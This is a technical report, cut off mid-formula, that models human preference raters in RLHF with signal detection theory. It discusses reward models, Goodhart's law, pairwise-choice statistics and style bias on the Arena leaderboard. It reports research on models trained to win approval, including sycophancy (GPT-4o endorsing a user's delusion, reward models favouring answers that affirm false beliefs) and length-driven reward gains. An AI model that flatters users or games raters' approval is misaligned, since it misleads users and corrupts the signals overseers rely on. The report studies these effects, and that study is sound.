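# Human raters as signal detectors when AI models are trained to win their approval

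## Preference training and signal detection theory

Preference training tunes a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or grade a model's answers, and an optimizer then adjusts the model to produce more of what they liked. Signal detection theory is older and comes from engineering and experimental psychology. It describes how an observer decides, from noisy evidence, whether a signal is present.

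In preference training, raters read a model's outputs and decide whether to approve them. Signal detection theory describes these judgments with two numbers. Sensitivity measures how well a rater tells sound outputs from flawed ones, and the criterion is how much evidence the rater needs before approving. Training constantly pushes the model to win approval, and either number may change as that pressure grows.

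### From labels to a trained model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) breaks the basic pipeline into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's request. They collect human judgments of its outputs and fit a second model, the reward model, to those judgments. Then they optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model being trained is the policy, which gives a probability distribution over possible outputs for any prompt.

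Lambert reports that raters most often see two outputs for the same prompt and mark which is better and by how much, on a five- or eight-point scale that training then usually reduces to a binary preference. Raters can also grade a single output from 1 to 5, and many chat products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Judging a single output is the simplest case for signal detection theory, and the theory's account of choosing between two outputs builds on it.

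An optimizer needs a score for every output it samples, which is more than people can supply, so developers use a reward model that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single score. If raters give a thumbs up or down, developers fit the model so that the score predicts the chance of approval. If raters choose between two outputs, developers fit it so that the difference between the two scores predicts which output the rater picks.

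In the last step the policy generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and the optimizer raises the probability of the high scorers. With nothing to hold it back, this process can run off into repeated text, sudden changes of language or strings of special characters. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

r = r_θ(x, y) − λ · D_KL( π(y|x) ‖ π_ref(y|x) )

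Here x is the prompt, y the output, r_θ the reward model's score, π the current policy and π_ref a frozen copy of an earlier policy, usually the one from which training began. The weight λ sets how strongly the objective penalizes drift from π_ref. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, defined for two distributions P and Q as the sum over all outputs of P(y) · log[P(y)/Q(y)]. It is zero when P and Q are identical and large when P puts much of its probability on outputs that Q would rarely produce. Summing over every possible text is impossible, so trainers estimate the divergence by sampling outputs from the current policy and averaging the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models assign to them. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations use this penalty as of 2026.

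The penalized objective has an exact solution, which shows what the procedure aims at:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r_θ(x, y) / λ ) / Z(x)

Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one, so ideal training produces the starting policy reweighted by predicted approval. If λ is 0.5 and two outputs were equally likely at the start, but one scores a point higher, that output ends up e² times as likely as the other, or about 7.4 times. The formula has no term for soundness, so an extra point has the same effect whether a correct argument or a confident tone earned it.

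Best-of-n selection applies the same kind of pressure without changing the model. It samples n outputs for a prompt, scores them and keeps the top one. Companies use related techniques in the expensive tiers of their chat products, and researchers use best-of-n as a baseline for training methods. Optimization pressure can be measured by n itself or by the KL divergence from the original distribution of outputs, which is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16 and 3.2 for n = 64. Reinforcement learning that changes the model's parameters typically moves the distribution much further.

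Lambert writes that preference data works best when it concerns outputs from the current family of models, so developers collect it in rounds. Meta collected 14 rounds for its Llama 2 chat models. From the second round on, raters judge a policy that earlier labels have already shaped.

### Approval is a proxy

Developers want sound outputs, but they measure raters' approval. The score used in training can differ from an output's quality because the reward model may mispredict the raters' approval and, separately, the raters may misjudge the output.

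A 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested only the reward model. They split their preference data in half, trained one reward model on each half, optimized a policy against the first model and measured its score on the second. By about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first model no longer carried over to the second. Because both reward models had learned from the same kind of labels, a flaw that raters habitually overlook would have raised both scores equally, and the comparison could not have revealed it.

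There are several reasons to expect flaws in preference labels. A label records only which of the outputs shown the rater preferred, so the winning output may still be wrong. Raters are mostly paid workers in a controlled setting, and their taste is used as a proxy for that of future users. They also respond to surface features that raise approval without making an output sounder. Lambert lists length, formatting, the opening words of an answer and agreement with the reader's views. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so agreeable that it endorsed a user's claim to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". Preference data that gives too much weight to supportiveness and too little to accuracy can reinforce such behaviour.

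The general principle is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In preference training, the reward typically climbs throughout, while real quality climbs for a time, peaks and then falls. This differs from overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and fails on new ones from the same task. Here, as Lambert stresses, the policy does get better at what the reward model scores, but higher scores eventually stop corresponding to better quality.

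Some modern training avoids the problem by not using raters. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can reward correctness directly. Raters matter most when no such check exists, which is also when their mistakes are hardest to notice.

Goodhart's law predicts that approval will become a worse guide to quality, but it doesn't specify what has gone wrong in the rater's judgment. The flawed outputs may have come to look just like the sound ones, or they may still look different and the rater may have begun to approve outputs on weaker evidence. In both cases the rater approves more flawed outputs. Engineers and psychologists developed signal detection theory to tell these two explanations apart.

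### Evidence and threshold

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces the theory with the example of a walk on a foggy night. An observer hears something like footsteps, sees a vague outline and smells a trace of perfume, any of which may mean that someone is coming down the street. The observer combines these cues into a single quantity, the strength of the evidence that a person is there. This quantity is higher on average when someone is there, but it varies from one occasion to the next with the fog and the observer's nervous system. The observer says "yes" when it passes some threshold.

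A rater reading a model's answer to a tax question is much like an observer trying to detect a faint signal. The rater may notice that a figure looks right, a cited rule is familiar, and a step seems abrupt, and these cues combine into an overall strength of evidence that the answer is sound. This evidence varies because some sound outputs look shaky, some flawed ones look excellent, and the same rater may read the same text more carefully in the morning than in the evening. The standard model assumes that the evidence is normally distributed for both sound and flawed outputs, with the same standard deviation but a higher mean for sound ones. The rater approves an output whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold.

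Approval counts as the positive response, and a sound output is the "signal". Four outcomes are possible:

| | Rater approves | Rater rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Sound output | Hit | Miss |
| Flawed output | False approval | Correct rejection |

Each row adds up to 100%, so two numbers describe the whole table. The hit rate H is the share of sound outputs that the rater approves. The false-approval rate F (the "false-alarm rate" in textbooks) is the share of flawed outputs that the rater approves.

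To get from these rates to the two quantities of interest, measure the evidence in standard deviations and put zero halfway between the two means. If d′ (read "d-prime") is the distance between the means, flawed outputs centre on −d′/2 and sound ones on +d′/2. Call the position of the threshold c. The share of each distribution that lies above the threshold is then

H = Φ(d′/2 − c) and F = Φ(−d′/2 − c),

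where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Write z(p) for the inverse, the point below which a share p of the distribution lies. Applying it to both equations and solving gives

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

When sensitivity (d′) is zero, sound and flawed outputs look the same to the rater, who can do no better than guess. When the criterion (c) is zero, the rater's threshold sits midway between the two distributions; a negative value means the rater is lenient, and a positive value means the rater is strict. The best threshold depends on how common flawed outputs are and how much harm each kind of mistake does, so a stricter rater is not always a better one.

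Much of the work on oversight uses the opposite convention, with the error as the signal and rejection as the positive response. This leaves d′ unchanged but flips the sign of c, so a negative c in that work means a readiness to reject. Landy measures c from the centre of the noise distribution, and subtracting d′/2 converts it to the scale used here. In Landy's example, an observer says "yes" on 47 of 60 signal trials and 21 of 60 noise trials, which gives a d′ of 1.17 and a criterion of 0.385. The converted criterion is −0.20, which is slightly lenient.

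d′ has no finite value when a rater approves every sound output or rejects every flawed one, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. The usual remedy is to add half a judgment to each of the four cells before calculating. This lowers d′ only from 1.17 to 1.15 for Landy's 120 trials, but it can change d′ substantially when a rater makes only ten or twenty judgments.

### Two raters with the same accuracy

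A rater who approves 77.3% of sound outputs and 22.7% of flawed ones has z-scores of 0.75 and −0.75, so d′ is 1.5 and c is 0. A more lenient rater with the same d′ but a c of −0.75 approves 93.3% of sound outputs and half of the flawed ones. On an even mix of sound and flawed outputs, the lenient rater's accuracy is 71.7%, compared with 77.3% for the first rater.

The lenient rater's accuracy of 71.7% is the same as that of a rater with an unbiased threshold and a lower d′, about 1.15. A manager who saw only the accuracy would probably conclude that the lenient rater was worse at the job. The figures below follow from the formulas above, for 1,000 sound and 1,000 flawed outputs.

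| Rater | d′ | c | Sound outputs approved | Flawed outputs approved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.5 | 0 | 773 | 227 | 77.3% |
| Lenient | 1.5 | −0.75 | 933 | 500 | 71.7% |
| Less able | 1.15 | 0 | 717 | 283 | 71.7% |

The two weaker raters need different remedies. Telling the lenient rater to be stricter could bring them up to the baseline. The same instruction would make the less able rater worse, because their threshold is already in the best place for an even mix of sound and flawed outputs. More time, more knowledge or better tools would help them instead. The lenient rater adds 500 flawed outputs to the approved training examples, compared with 283 for the less able rater, but the less able rater rejects over four times as many sound ones.

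Accuracy also depends on the share of outputs that are flawed. The lenient rater scores 84.7% and appears to be the best of the three when a fifth of the outputs are flawed, but scores 58.7% when four fifths are flawed, despite applying the same standard. The mix of outputs changes as a model improves, so a rater's accuracy can rise or fall over a project even if the rater doesn't change.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all of a rater's possible thresholds at once. It plots H against F as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. With d′ at 1.5, the curve passes through F = 0.07 and H = 0.50 for a strict rater, 0.23 and 0.77 at the midpoint, and 0.50 and 0.93 for a lenient rater. Changing the threshold moves the rater along the curve, while changing sensitivity moves the rater to a different curve. The area under the curve measures sensitivity across all thresholds,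 from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. It is about 0.86 for a d′ of 1.5 and 0.79 for a d′ of 1.15. Researchers can measure several points on the curve in one session by asking for graded answers, because a scale from 1 to 5 applies four thresholds at once.

Plotting the ROC curve with z-scores on both axes also tests the model's most doubtful assumption, that the two distributions have the same spread. If they do, the curve is a straight line with a slope of one. Perceptual experiments often find other slopes, and there is no obvious reason why flawed outputs, whose mistakes range from glaring to well hidden, should vary exactly as much as sound ones. When the spreads differ, a d′ calculated from a single pair of H and F depends partly on the threshold, so a rater who has only become more lenient can appear to have gained or lost sensitivity. The simple formulas are still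 a sensible starting point, but a small change in d′ is weak evidence of a change in sensitivity when each d′ comes from a single pair of rates.

### From radar to the oversight of AI

The idea that a judgment is a noisy measurement goes back to Gustav Fechner, who in 1860 used it to explain why people sometimes judge the lighter of two weights to be the heavier. In 1927 Louis Thurstone applied similar mathematics to preferences, which have no physical scale. Signal detection theory itself dates from the early 1950s. Landy traces its first papers to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox and to Van Meter and Middleton in 1954. These papers dealt with signals passing through noisy channels, a problem that had become pressing because radar operators had to decide whether a blip on the screen was an aircraft. Tanner and Swets applied the theory to vision the same year, and Green and Swets summed up the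 early work in their 1966 textbook, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. The theory has since become a standard tool in research on memory, radiology and airport baggage screening, where people must make yes-or-no decisions on imperfect evidence.

Researchers have only recently applied signal detection theory to people who supervise AI. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) notes that laws require effective human oversight of high-risk systems and argues that such oversight depends on reliably detecting errors. It proposes signal detection theory as the framework for studying what affects an overseer's sensitivity and response bias. The paper also extends the framework to unfair outputs, noting that someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Similarly, H and F can't be calculated for raters until someone has decided which outputs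 count as sound.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, built the idea into a general framework for oversight. In their account, overseers gather cues until the evidence warrants stepping in, and monitoring fails if the cues are missing, unnoticed or misread. Later experiments include two online studies, reported in *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence*, of people checking information that an AI system had extracted. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models the recipients of AI advice as signal detectors and uses the same convention as this report, in which accepting correct advice is a hit and accepting incorrect advice is a false alarm.

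*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) gives the clearest example of a change that accuracy hides. In the study, 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. The system gave them either a direct recommendation or material for exploring the evidence without one. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but the criterion, c, did. Compared with people working alone, those who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was present, with c lower by 0.19 for a bare recommendation and by 0.34 for one with an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation showed no significant shift. Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their thresholds were no different. Each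 person made only ten judgments in training and ten in the test, so the individual estimates are rough, and the study could have missed a small difference in d′.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied the same analysis to AI overseers. Five language models judged restaurant recommendations, each either correct or with one planted error. The researchers varied how much detail the recommender gave about its own checking. Long, rigorous-sounding accounts made some overseers stricter rather than more lenient. They still caught nearly all the errors, but in the most susceptible model the share of correct recommendations rejected rose from 58% to 96%. The effect was concentrated in the three open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download), and the two stronger proprietary models hardly changed. The overseers could always see the evidence of each error,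 so the study provides much better evidence about their thresholds than about their sensitivity to errors that are hard to find.

In both experiments the researchers kept the material under judgment fixed, so they could see the effect of the display. In preference training, the outputs change because of the judgments. Research on preference training rarely describes raters in terms of sensitivity and criterion. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), it usually assumes a stable preference with random noise that enough labels will average away. A threshold that all the raters shift in the same direction would not average away. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which shares its title with Lambert's textbook, describes models in which each rater has a "rationality" parameter for how closely that person's choices follow the underlying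 reward. This parameter resembles sensitivity, but the models do not include a criterion. Decisions about whom to hire, how to word the instructions and how to check the labels could affect both, but *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) found that developers' technical reports often justify these decisions only partly or not at all.

No single work appears to model raters whose judgments shape the outputs they see next. Such a model would have to use psychophysics to describe the rater, preference learning theory to describe how the outputs change, and numbers from experiments that were mostly designed to measure other things.

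## Approving one answer and choosing between two

When a rater approves or rejects a single output, the verdict depends on whether the evidence passes the rater's threshold. A rater choosing between two outputs for the same prompt needs no threshold and picks the one that made the stronger impression, so a strict rater and a lenient rater with the same sensitivity will choose equally well. Comparisons therefore suit projects that collect labels from many people, who may have different ideas of what counts as good enough.

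A comparison also yields a winner when neither output deserves approval. If raters see random pairs and a fifth of outputs are flawed, 32% of pairs contain one sound and one flawed output, and 4% contain two flawed ones. If four fifths of outputs are flawed, the share of mixed pairs is still 32%, but 64% of pairs contain two flawed outputs. The label marks a flawed output as the winner in all of those pairs, however able the rater is.

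### The chance of picking the sound output

In a mixed pair, subtract the rater's impression of the flawed output from the impression of the sound one, and the difference averages d′. Each impression has a variance of 1 and the variances of independent quantities add up, so the difference has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The rater picks the sound output whenever the difference is above zero, which happens with probability

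P(sound output chosen) = Φ(d′/√2).

The table compares this with how often a rater with the best possible threshold judges single outputs correctly when half are sound and half are flawed.

| d′ | Correct verdicts on single outputs | Correct choices in mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% |
| 1.0 | 69% | 76% |
| 1.5 | 77% | 86% |
| 3.0 | 93% | 98% |

Raters do better on pairs because they have two pieces of evidence. Landy shows this geometrically by plotting the impression of the left-hand item on one axis and that of the right-hand item on the other. The two possible arrangements then centre on points √2 · d′ apart, so choosing between two items is like giving a yes-or-no verdict with 1.41 times the sensitivity. Raters who are 86% accurate on pairs are about as sensitive as raters who are 77% accurate on single outputs. The formula d′ = √2 · z(P), where P is the share of correct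 choices, converts pairwise results to the common scale. An accuracy of 70% on mixed pairs corresponds to a d′ of only 0.74.

The share of correct choices also equals the area under the ROC curve for single verdicts. If the strength of evidence for a randomly drawn sound output serves as a threshold, the rater chooses correctly when the flawed output falls below it. Averaging the chance of a correct choice over all sound outputs adds up the area under the curve, slice by slice. This holds even when the distributions are not normal or have different spreads, so pairwise accuracy is useful when the simple formula for d′ may not apply.

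The formula Φ(d′/√2) assumes that the two impressions vary independently. But the difficulty of the topic and the rater's mood can affect the impressions of both answers to a prompt, and anything that raises both equally cancels out in the subtraction. If the impressions have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of their difference is √(2(1 − ρ)). With a ρ of 0.5, a rater with a d′ of 1.5 picks the sound output 93% of the time. Raters can also do worse than the formula predicts. Landy notes that people in perceptual experiments often detect a signal better in one of the two positions than in the other, and a rater who has just read one long answer may well skim the next.

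### From Thurstone to the reward model

The pairwise formula already appears in Thurstone's 1927 model of preferences, in which each item i has a mean μᵢ on a psychological scale, and the impression that it makes varies around that mean. The simplest version, known as Case V, assumes independent impressions with the same standard deviation σ, so that

P(i chosen over j) = Φ( (μᵢ − μⱼ) / (σ√2) ).

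Setting (μᵢ − μⱼ)/σ equal to d′ gives the formula for mixed pairs. Thurstone's model places each output at its own point on the scale, while d′ summarizes the distance between two classes of outputs. For a given d′, some mixed pairs will therefore be easy to judge and others nearly impossible.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe the general family to which such models belong. Each output y has a score r(y), and the chance that raters choose y₁ over y₂ is F(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where F is an increasing function that treats the two outputs symmetrically. Thurstone's F is the normal curve. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which replaces it with the logistic curve:

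P(y₁ chosen over y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y₁) − r(y₂)])).

Replacing Φ(d′/√2) with a logistic curve is convenient and changes the result little. If the score difference is about 1.2 times d′, the two curves stay within one percentage point of each other.

Developers fit the scores to the labels by minimizing a loss. For each labelled pair, Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.69 if the reward model scores both outputs equally, 0.13 if it scores the chosen output two points higher, and 2.13 if it scores the chosen output two points lower. If raters pick the sound output in 86% of mixed pairs, the average loss is lowest when the sound output scores about 1.8 points higher than the other. If they pick it in 64%, the best difference is about 0.57.

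Less sensitive raters therefore produce a smaller reward gap between sound and flawed outputs. Under the exact solution for penalized training with λ = 0.5, a gap of 1.8 points in favor of the sound output multiplies its odds over the flawed one by about 35, while a gap of 0.57 points multiplies them by about 3.

The scores have no natural zero. Adding ten points to the score of every output for a prompt leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the scores fit the labels exactly as well as before. No particular score means that an output is good enough, because the raters never had to say what was good enough.

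Some reward-learning models have a "rationality" parameter, β, that multiplies the difference in true reward before the logistic function is applied, so doubling β has the same effect on a given pair as doubling d′. Choices alone reveal only the product of β and the difference in quality. The same labels could come from perceptive raters who compared similar outputs or from less perceptive raters who compared very different ones. If the reward model gets worse at predicting choices, that is weak evidence that the raters have become less perceptive, because the outputs may have become more alike.

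### What is left of the criterion

A rater choosing between two outputs doesn't need an approval threshold but can still be biased. The rater may favour the left side of the screen, for example, and choose the right-hand output only if it seems better by some margin. With a d′ of 1.5 and a margin of 0.5, the rater picks the sound output 92% of the time when it is on the left and 76% of the time when it is on the right. When the two outputs are equally good, the rater picks the left-hand one 64% of the time. Putting the outputs on random sides stops this bias from favouring any one model, but the bias still lowers overall accuracy slightly, from 86% to 84%.

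Researchers can also separate the side bias from sensitivity by treating "sound output on the left" as the signal and "left" as the positive response, then dividing z(H) − z(F) by √2. In the example this gives the true d′ of 1.5, whereas converting the overall accuracy of 84% gives 1.41.

Side bias appears in real votes. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is a public website that shows visitors answers from two anonymous models and ranks models by the votes. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into two-model comparisons. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports two biases in the resulting votes, one towards the model on the left and one towards models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies in the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to its Bradley–Terry model to estimate the biases and keep them out of the model scores.

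A second remnant of the criterion appears when raters can declare a tie. A rater might declare one whenever the two impressions differ by less than some amount τ, which makes the tie band 2τ wide. The results on mixed pairs for a d′ of 1.5 are as follows.

| τ | Picks sound output | Declares a tie | Picks flawed output | Accuracy of picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 0% | 14% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 16% | 8% | 91% |
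| 1.0 | 64% | 32% | 4% | 94% |

The rater's sensitivity is the same in every row, but a team that discards ties and checks only the remaining labels would conclude that the rater with the widest band was the best judge. The instructions and the interface help set the band's width. Lambert describes a five-point preference scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that forces a choice because it has no middle.

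The plain Bradley–Terry model does not allow for ties, and *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) criticizes Arena's original ranking method for leaving them out. A common extension, the Rao–Kupper model, subtracts a threshold η from the score difference before applying the logistic curve. An output then wins only if its lead is large enough, and the remaining probability goes to ties. When η is zero, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

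The share of ties depends on the prompts as well as the tie band, so we can't infer the band from that share alone. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three sets of Arena votes, the largest with 106,000 comparisons among 55 models. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws. The usual rating systems treat a draw as a sign that two models are equally good and move their ratings closer together. When the researchers skipped those updates, the ratings predicted later votes better by a relative 1–3%, even though those votes still included draws.

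They also had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of the prompts in 3,000 comparisons. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. How close the two models were in the rankings made almost no difference, except that draws were slightly rarer between the most unequal models. A rise in draws could mean that raters have become more hesitant, that the models have become more alike or that users have started asking easier questions.

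When raters can reject both outputs, their votes again depend on the ordinary criterion. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which accompanied the release of 140,000 conversations from 2025, lists four possible votes: the left model, the right model, a tie and "both bad". Suppose a rater with a d′ of 1.5 votes "both bad" whenever neither output passes the approval threshold. With c at 0, the rater rejects 60% of pairs in which both outputs are flawed. With c at −0.75, the rater rejects only 25% of them. A forced choice between left and right would show no change. A project loses this information if it drops the "both bad" option or merges it with ordinary ties. Arena's new comparisons inside one-model chats lose it too, because Arena counts only votes for one side or the other. Drift in the "both bad" votes could mean that the threshold is moving, though it can have other causes.

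### When the flawed output looks better

So far the rater's mistakes have come from noise, and noise favours neither output. Surface features cause mistakes that all point the same way. To include them, write the evidence in a comparison as

evidence = quality difference + b × feature difference + noise,

where b is the weight that the rater gives to a feature such as length, and the noise has a standard deviation of √2 as before. Suppose that the sound output has a quality advantage of 1. Without surface differences, the rater picks it 76% of the time. If the flawed output is longer and more polished, and this is worth 0.8 to the rater, the net advantage shrinks to 0.2 and the rater picks the sound output only 56% of the time. If the polish is worth 1.5, the figure drops to 36%.

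Hiring more raters reduces the noise but does not change b. With 400 raters, a researcher could estimate the net advantage in the 56% case with a standard error of about 0.09, but the estimate would settle close to 0.2 when the true quality difference is 1. In the 36% case, extra raters make the outcome worse. One rater picks the sound output 36% of the time, but a majority of 25 raters picks it only about 8% of the time, and a majority of 101 raters about 0.2% of the time. Averaging helps when some raters like long answers and others dislike them, because their weights partly cancel. Their average bias stays in the labels, and a reward model that fits the labels well will learn it along with the quality difference.

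A surface feature can look like a change in sensitivity or in criterion, depending on which outputs have it. If a rater has a d′ of 1.5 and a c of 0, and added polish raises the rater's impression of every output, sound or flawed, by 0.75 on the same scale, the rater's approval rates will match those of a lenient rater with a c of −0.75, although the rater's standard hasn't moved. In comparisons the polish cancels out and accuracy stays at 86%. If only the flawed outputs gain the polish, d′ falls to 0.75 and pairwise accuracy drops to 70%. Collecting both kinds of judgment on the same outputs would therefore help to show which effect a surface feature is having.

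### Length, assertiveness and agreement

Length was one of the first surface features that worried RLHF researchers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained policies on three preference datasets and found that longer outputs accounted for much of the improvement in reward. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of RLHF's gains over the starting models. They attributed this mostly to reward models, which easily pick up length patterns in the preference data. The study is therefore better evidence about what reward models learn from labels than about the size of b in individual raters.

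In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer more or less assertively and asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. Assertiveness led the workers to underestimate the rate of factual errors. Either lower sensitivity or a more lenient criterion could explain this, and the result does not show which of the two changed.

Agreement with the user is harder to isolate, since an answer that agrees is often also correct. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used a language model to label the features of about 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data, then fitted a regression to the human choices. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary, raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even when the analysis controlled for truthfulness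 and other qualities.

Shapira and colleagues work out when such a preference enters the reward. They consider pairs of answers to prompts in which the user holds a false belief, where one answer endorses the belief and the other corrects it. For each pair they take the log-odds that raters choose the endorsing answer, and they average these over all pairs. If the reward model's form fits the raters' choices, endorsing answers receive a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when the average log-odds is positive.

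The average can be negative even when endorsing answers win most pairs. If raters choose the endorsing answer 55% of the time in each of nine pairs, each pair contributes 0.2, for a total of 1.8. If they choose it only 2% of the time in a tenth pair, that pair contributes −3.9, which makes the average negative. Counting wins can therefore give the wrong idea of what the reward model will learn.

To find out how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken view, for example "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In other conversations, the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the endorsing answers had the higher average score. Optimization can then amplify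 this bias. Because the experiment measured reward models, it shows how often the reward is biased towards agreement but not how much of that bias came from the raters.

The paper offers two explanations of why raters might favour agreement. They may find a supportive answer kinder even if they know it is wrong, or they may share the user's misconception and reward the answer that matches their own belief. The second mechanism should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as in many chat products. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that having different people write the prompts and judge the answers would produce less sycophantic models, but they did not test this. Lambert points out that separate raters would make long conversations difficult to collect, because someone has to choose an answer before the conversation can continue.

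### How Arena adjusts for style

Arena's votes offer the largest public attempt to estimate b. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) announced a version of the leaderboard that takes style into account (LMSYS was the research group that then ran the site). The method adds style terms to the Bradley–Terry regression:

log-odds that A beats B = score of A − score of B + Σ γₖ × (difference in feature k).

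The four features are length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold elements. For each one, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers' values by the sum of those values, then normalizes the result. The division makes a gap of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models process) count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are otherwise equal, one unit of normalized length difference raises the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. The same difference in lists raises the chance for the answer with more lists to just under 51%. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with more lists also tend to be longer.

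Adjusting for style with coefficients of this size changed the order of the leaderboard. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Many models had nearly equal scores, so a modest effect of style could move a model past several others.

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the analysis, using a language model to classify the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of comparisons and negative ones in 78%. These are raw win rates, and the models that wrote enthusiastic answers may also have been better or wordier. In the regression, the coefficient for length was 0.238, while that for a very positive tone was only 0.029. Emoji had practically no effect.

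Tone was difficult to separate from content. Very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, which makes little sense if voters simply dislike a negative tone. LMArena's examples of very negative answers include a blunt, correct explanation that Egypt was never transported across the Golden Gate Bridge. A classifier that labels justified corrections as hostile will distort the measured effect of tone.

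Developers had already begun to exploit voters' tastes. That same month, LMArena said that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The experimental Llama 4 model was among those that dropped when LMArena controlled for style and sentiment. LMArena found that the style coefficients stayed fairly stable in votes from April to July 2025, so there was no sign that voters were learning to discount style.

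Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control, and LMArena's *arena rank*, the open-source code behind them, extends the Bradley–Terry model to include style features. The effect of style on votes seems to depend on the task, since Arena noticed different effects in search and made the unadjusted ranking the default there in August 2025. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a competing leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time, which can influence a vote even though it isn't part of the answer.

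After controlling for known features, a single score still represents every kind of quality. Wu and Aji (2025), cited by Tang and colleagues, found that single Elo ratings give too much weight to fluent style and too little to factual correctness, and proposed rating models separately on several dimensions.

Correcting for length can also go too far. LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational and that longer answers may in fact be better, for example because they work through the reasoning. If so, the length coefficient combines a bias towards padding with a justified preference for fuller answers, and removing the whole effect would penalize models for being thorough. LMSYS hoped to run randomized trials, which could vary an answer's length while keeping its content the same. With an answer key, researchers could also check how often voters choose the longer answer when it is the flawed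 one.

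## Raters without an answer key

Calculating H and F requires an answer key, a set of labels that identify sound outputs more reliably than the rater does. Developers seldom have one for the outputs that raters judge. Without a key, the meaning of sensitivity depends on what the rater is judging.

### Facts, expert judgment and taste

A model's answer that gives the wrong deadline for a tax return is flawed whatever the rater thinks of it. For checkable facts like this, d′ has its ordinary meaning, and a developer who pays to check the answers can measure it.

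The scoring guide for a school essay implies that each essay has a right score, but the only way to find that score is to ask readers, who can be wrong. A rater's sensitivity is still the distance between the evidence from better essays and the evidence from worse ones, but nobody can be certain which essays are better. A researcher who uses an expert's scores as the answer key measures agreement with the expert, including the expert's mistakes.

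Those mistakes can make the measured d′ too low or too high. Suppose a rater has a d′ of 1.5 and a c of 0, half the outputs are sound, and the expert mislabels a tenth of the sound outputs and a tenth of the unsound ones. If the expert and the rater make their mistakes independently, the measured d′ is 1.16. If the rater also misjudges every output that the expert mislabels, the measured d′ is about 2.3.

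When raters judge by taste, there may be no expert who can check their judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair used personal details from their past chats, and the other did not. Under ordinary instructions, participants preferred the personalized answer in 38.7% of comparisons and the other in 41.9%. If a participant found an answer intrusive, nobody else could have shown that judgment to be wrong.

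Developers use preference labels to predict what the rater, or people like them, will want later. We can therefore ask whether a rater who sees the same two answers again makes the same choice. If "sound" just meant "what this person prefers at the moment of clicking", d′ would be meaningless, because the rater would by definition approve every sound output and no flawed one.

Suppose that the rater has a settled preference and follows it with probability p each time. Two independent choices then agree with probability

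A = p² + (1 − p)².

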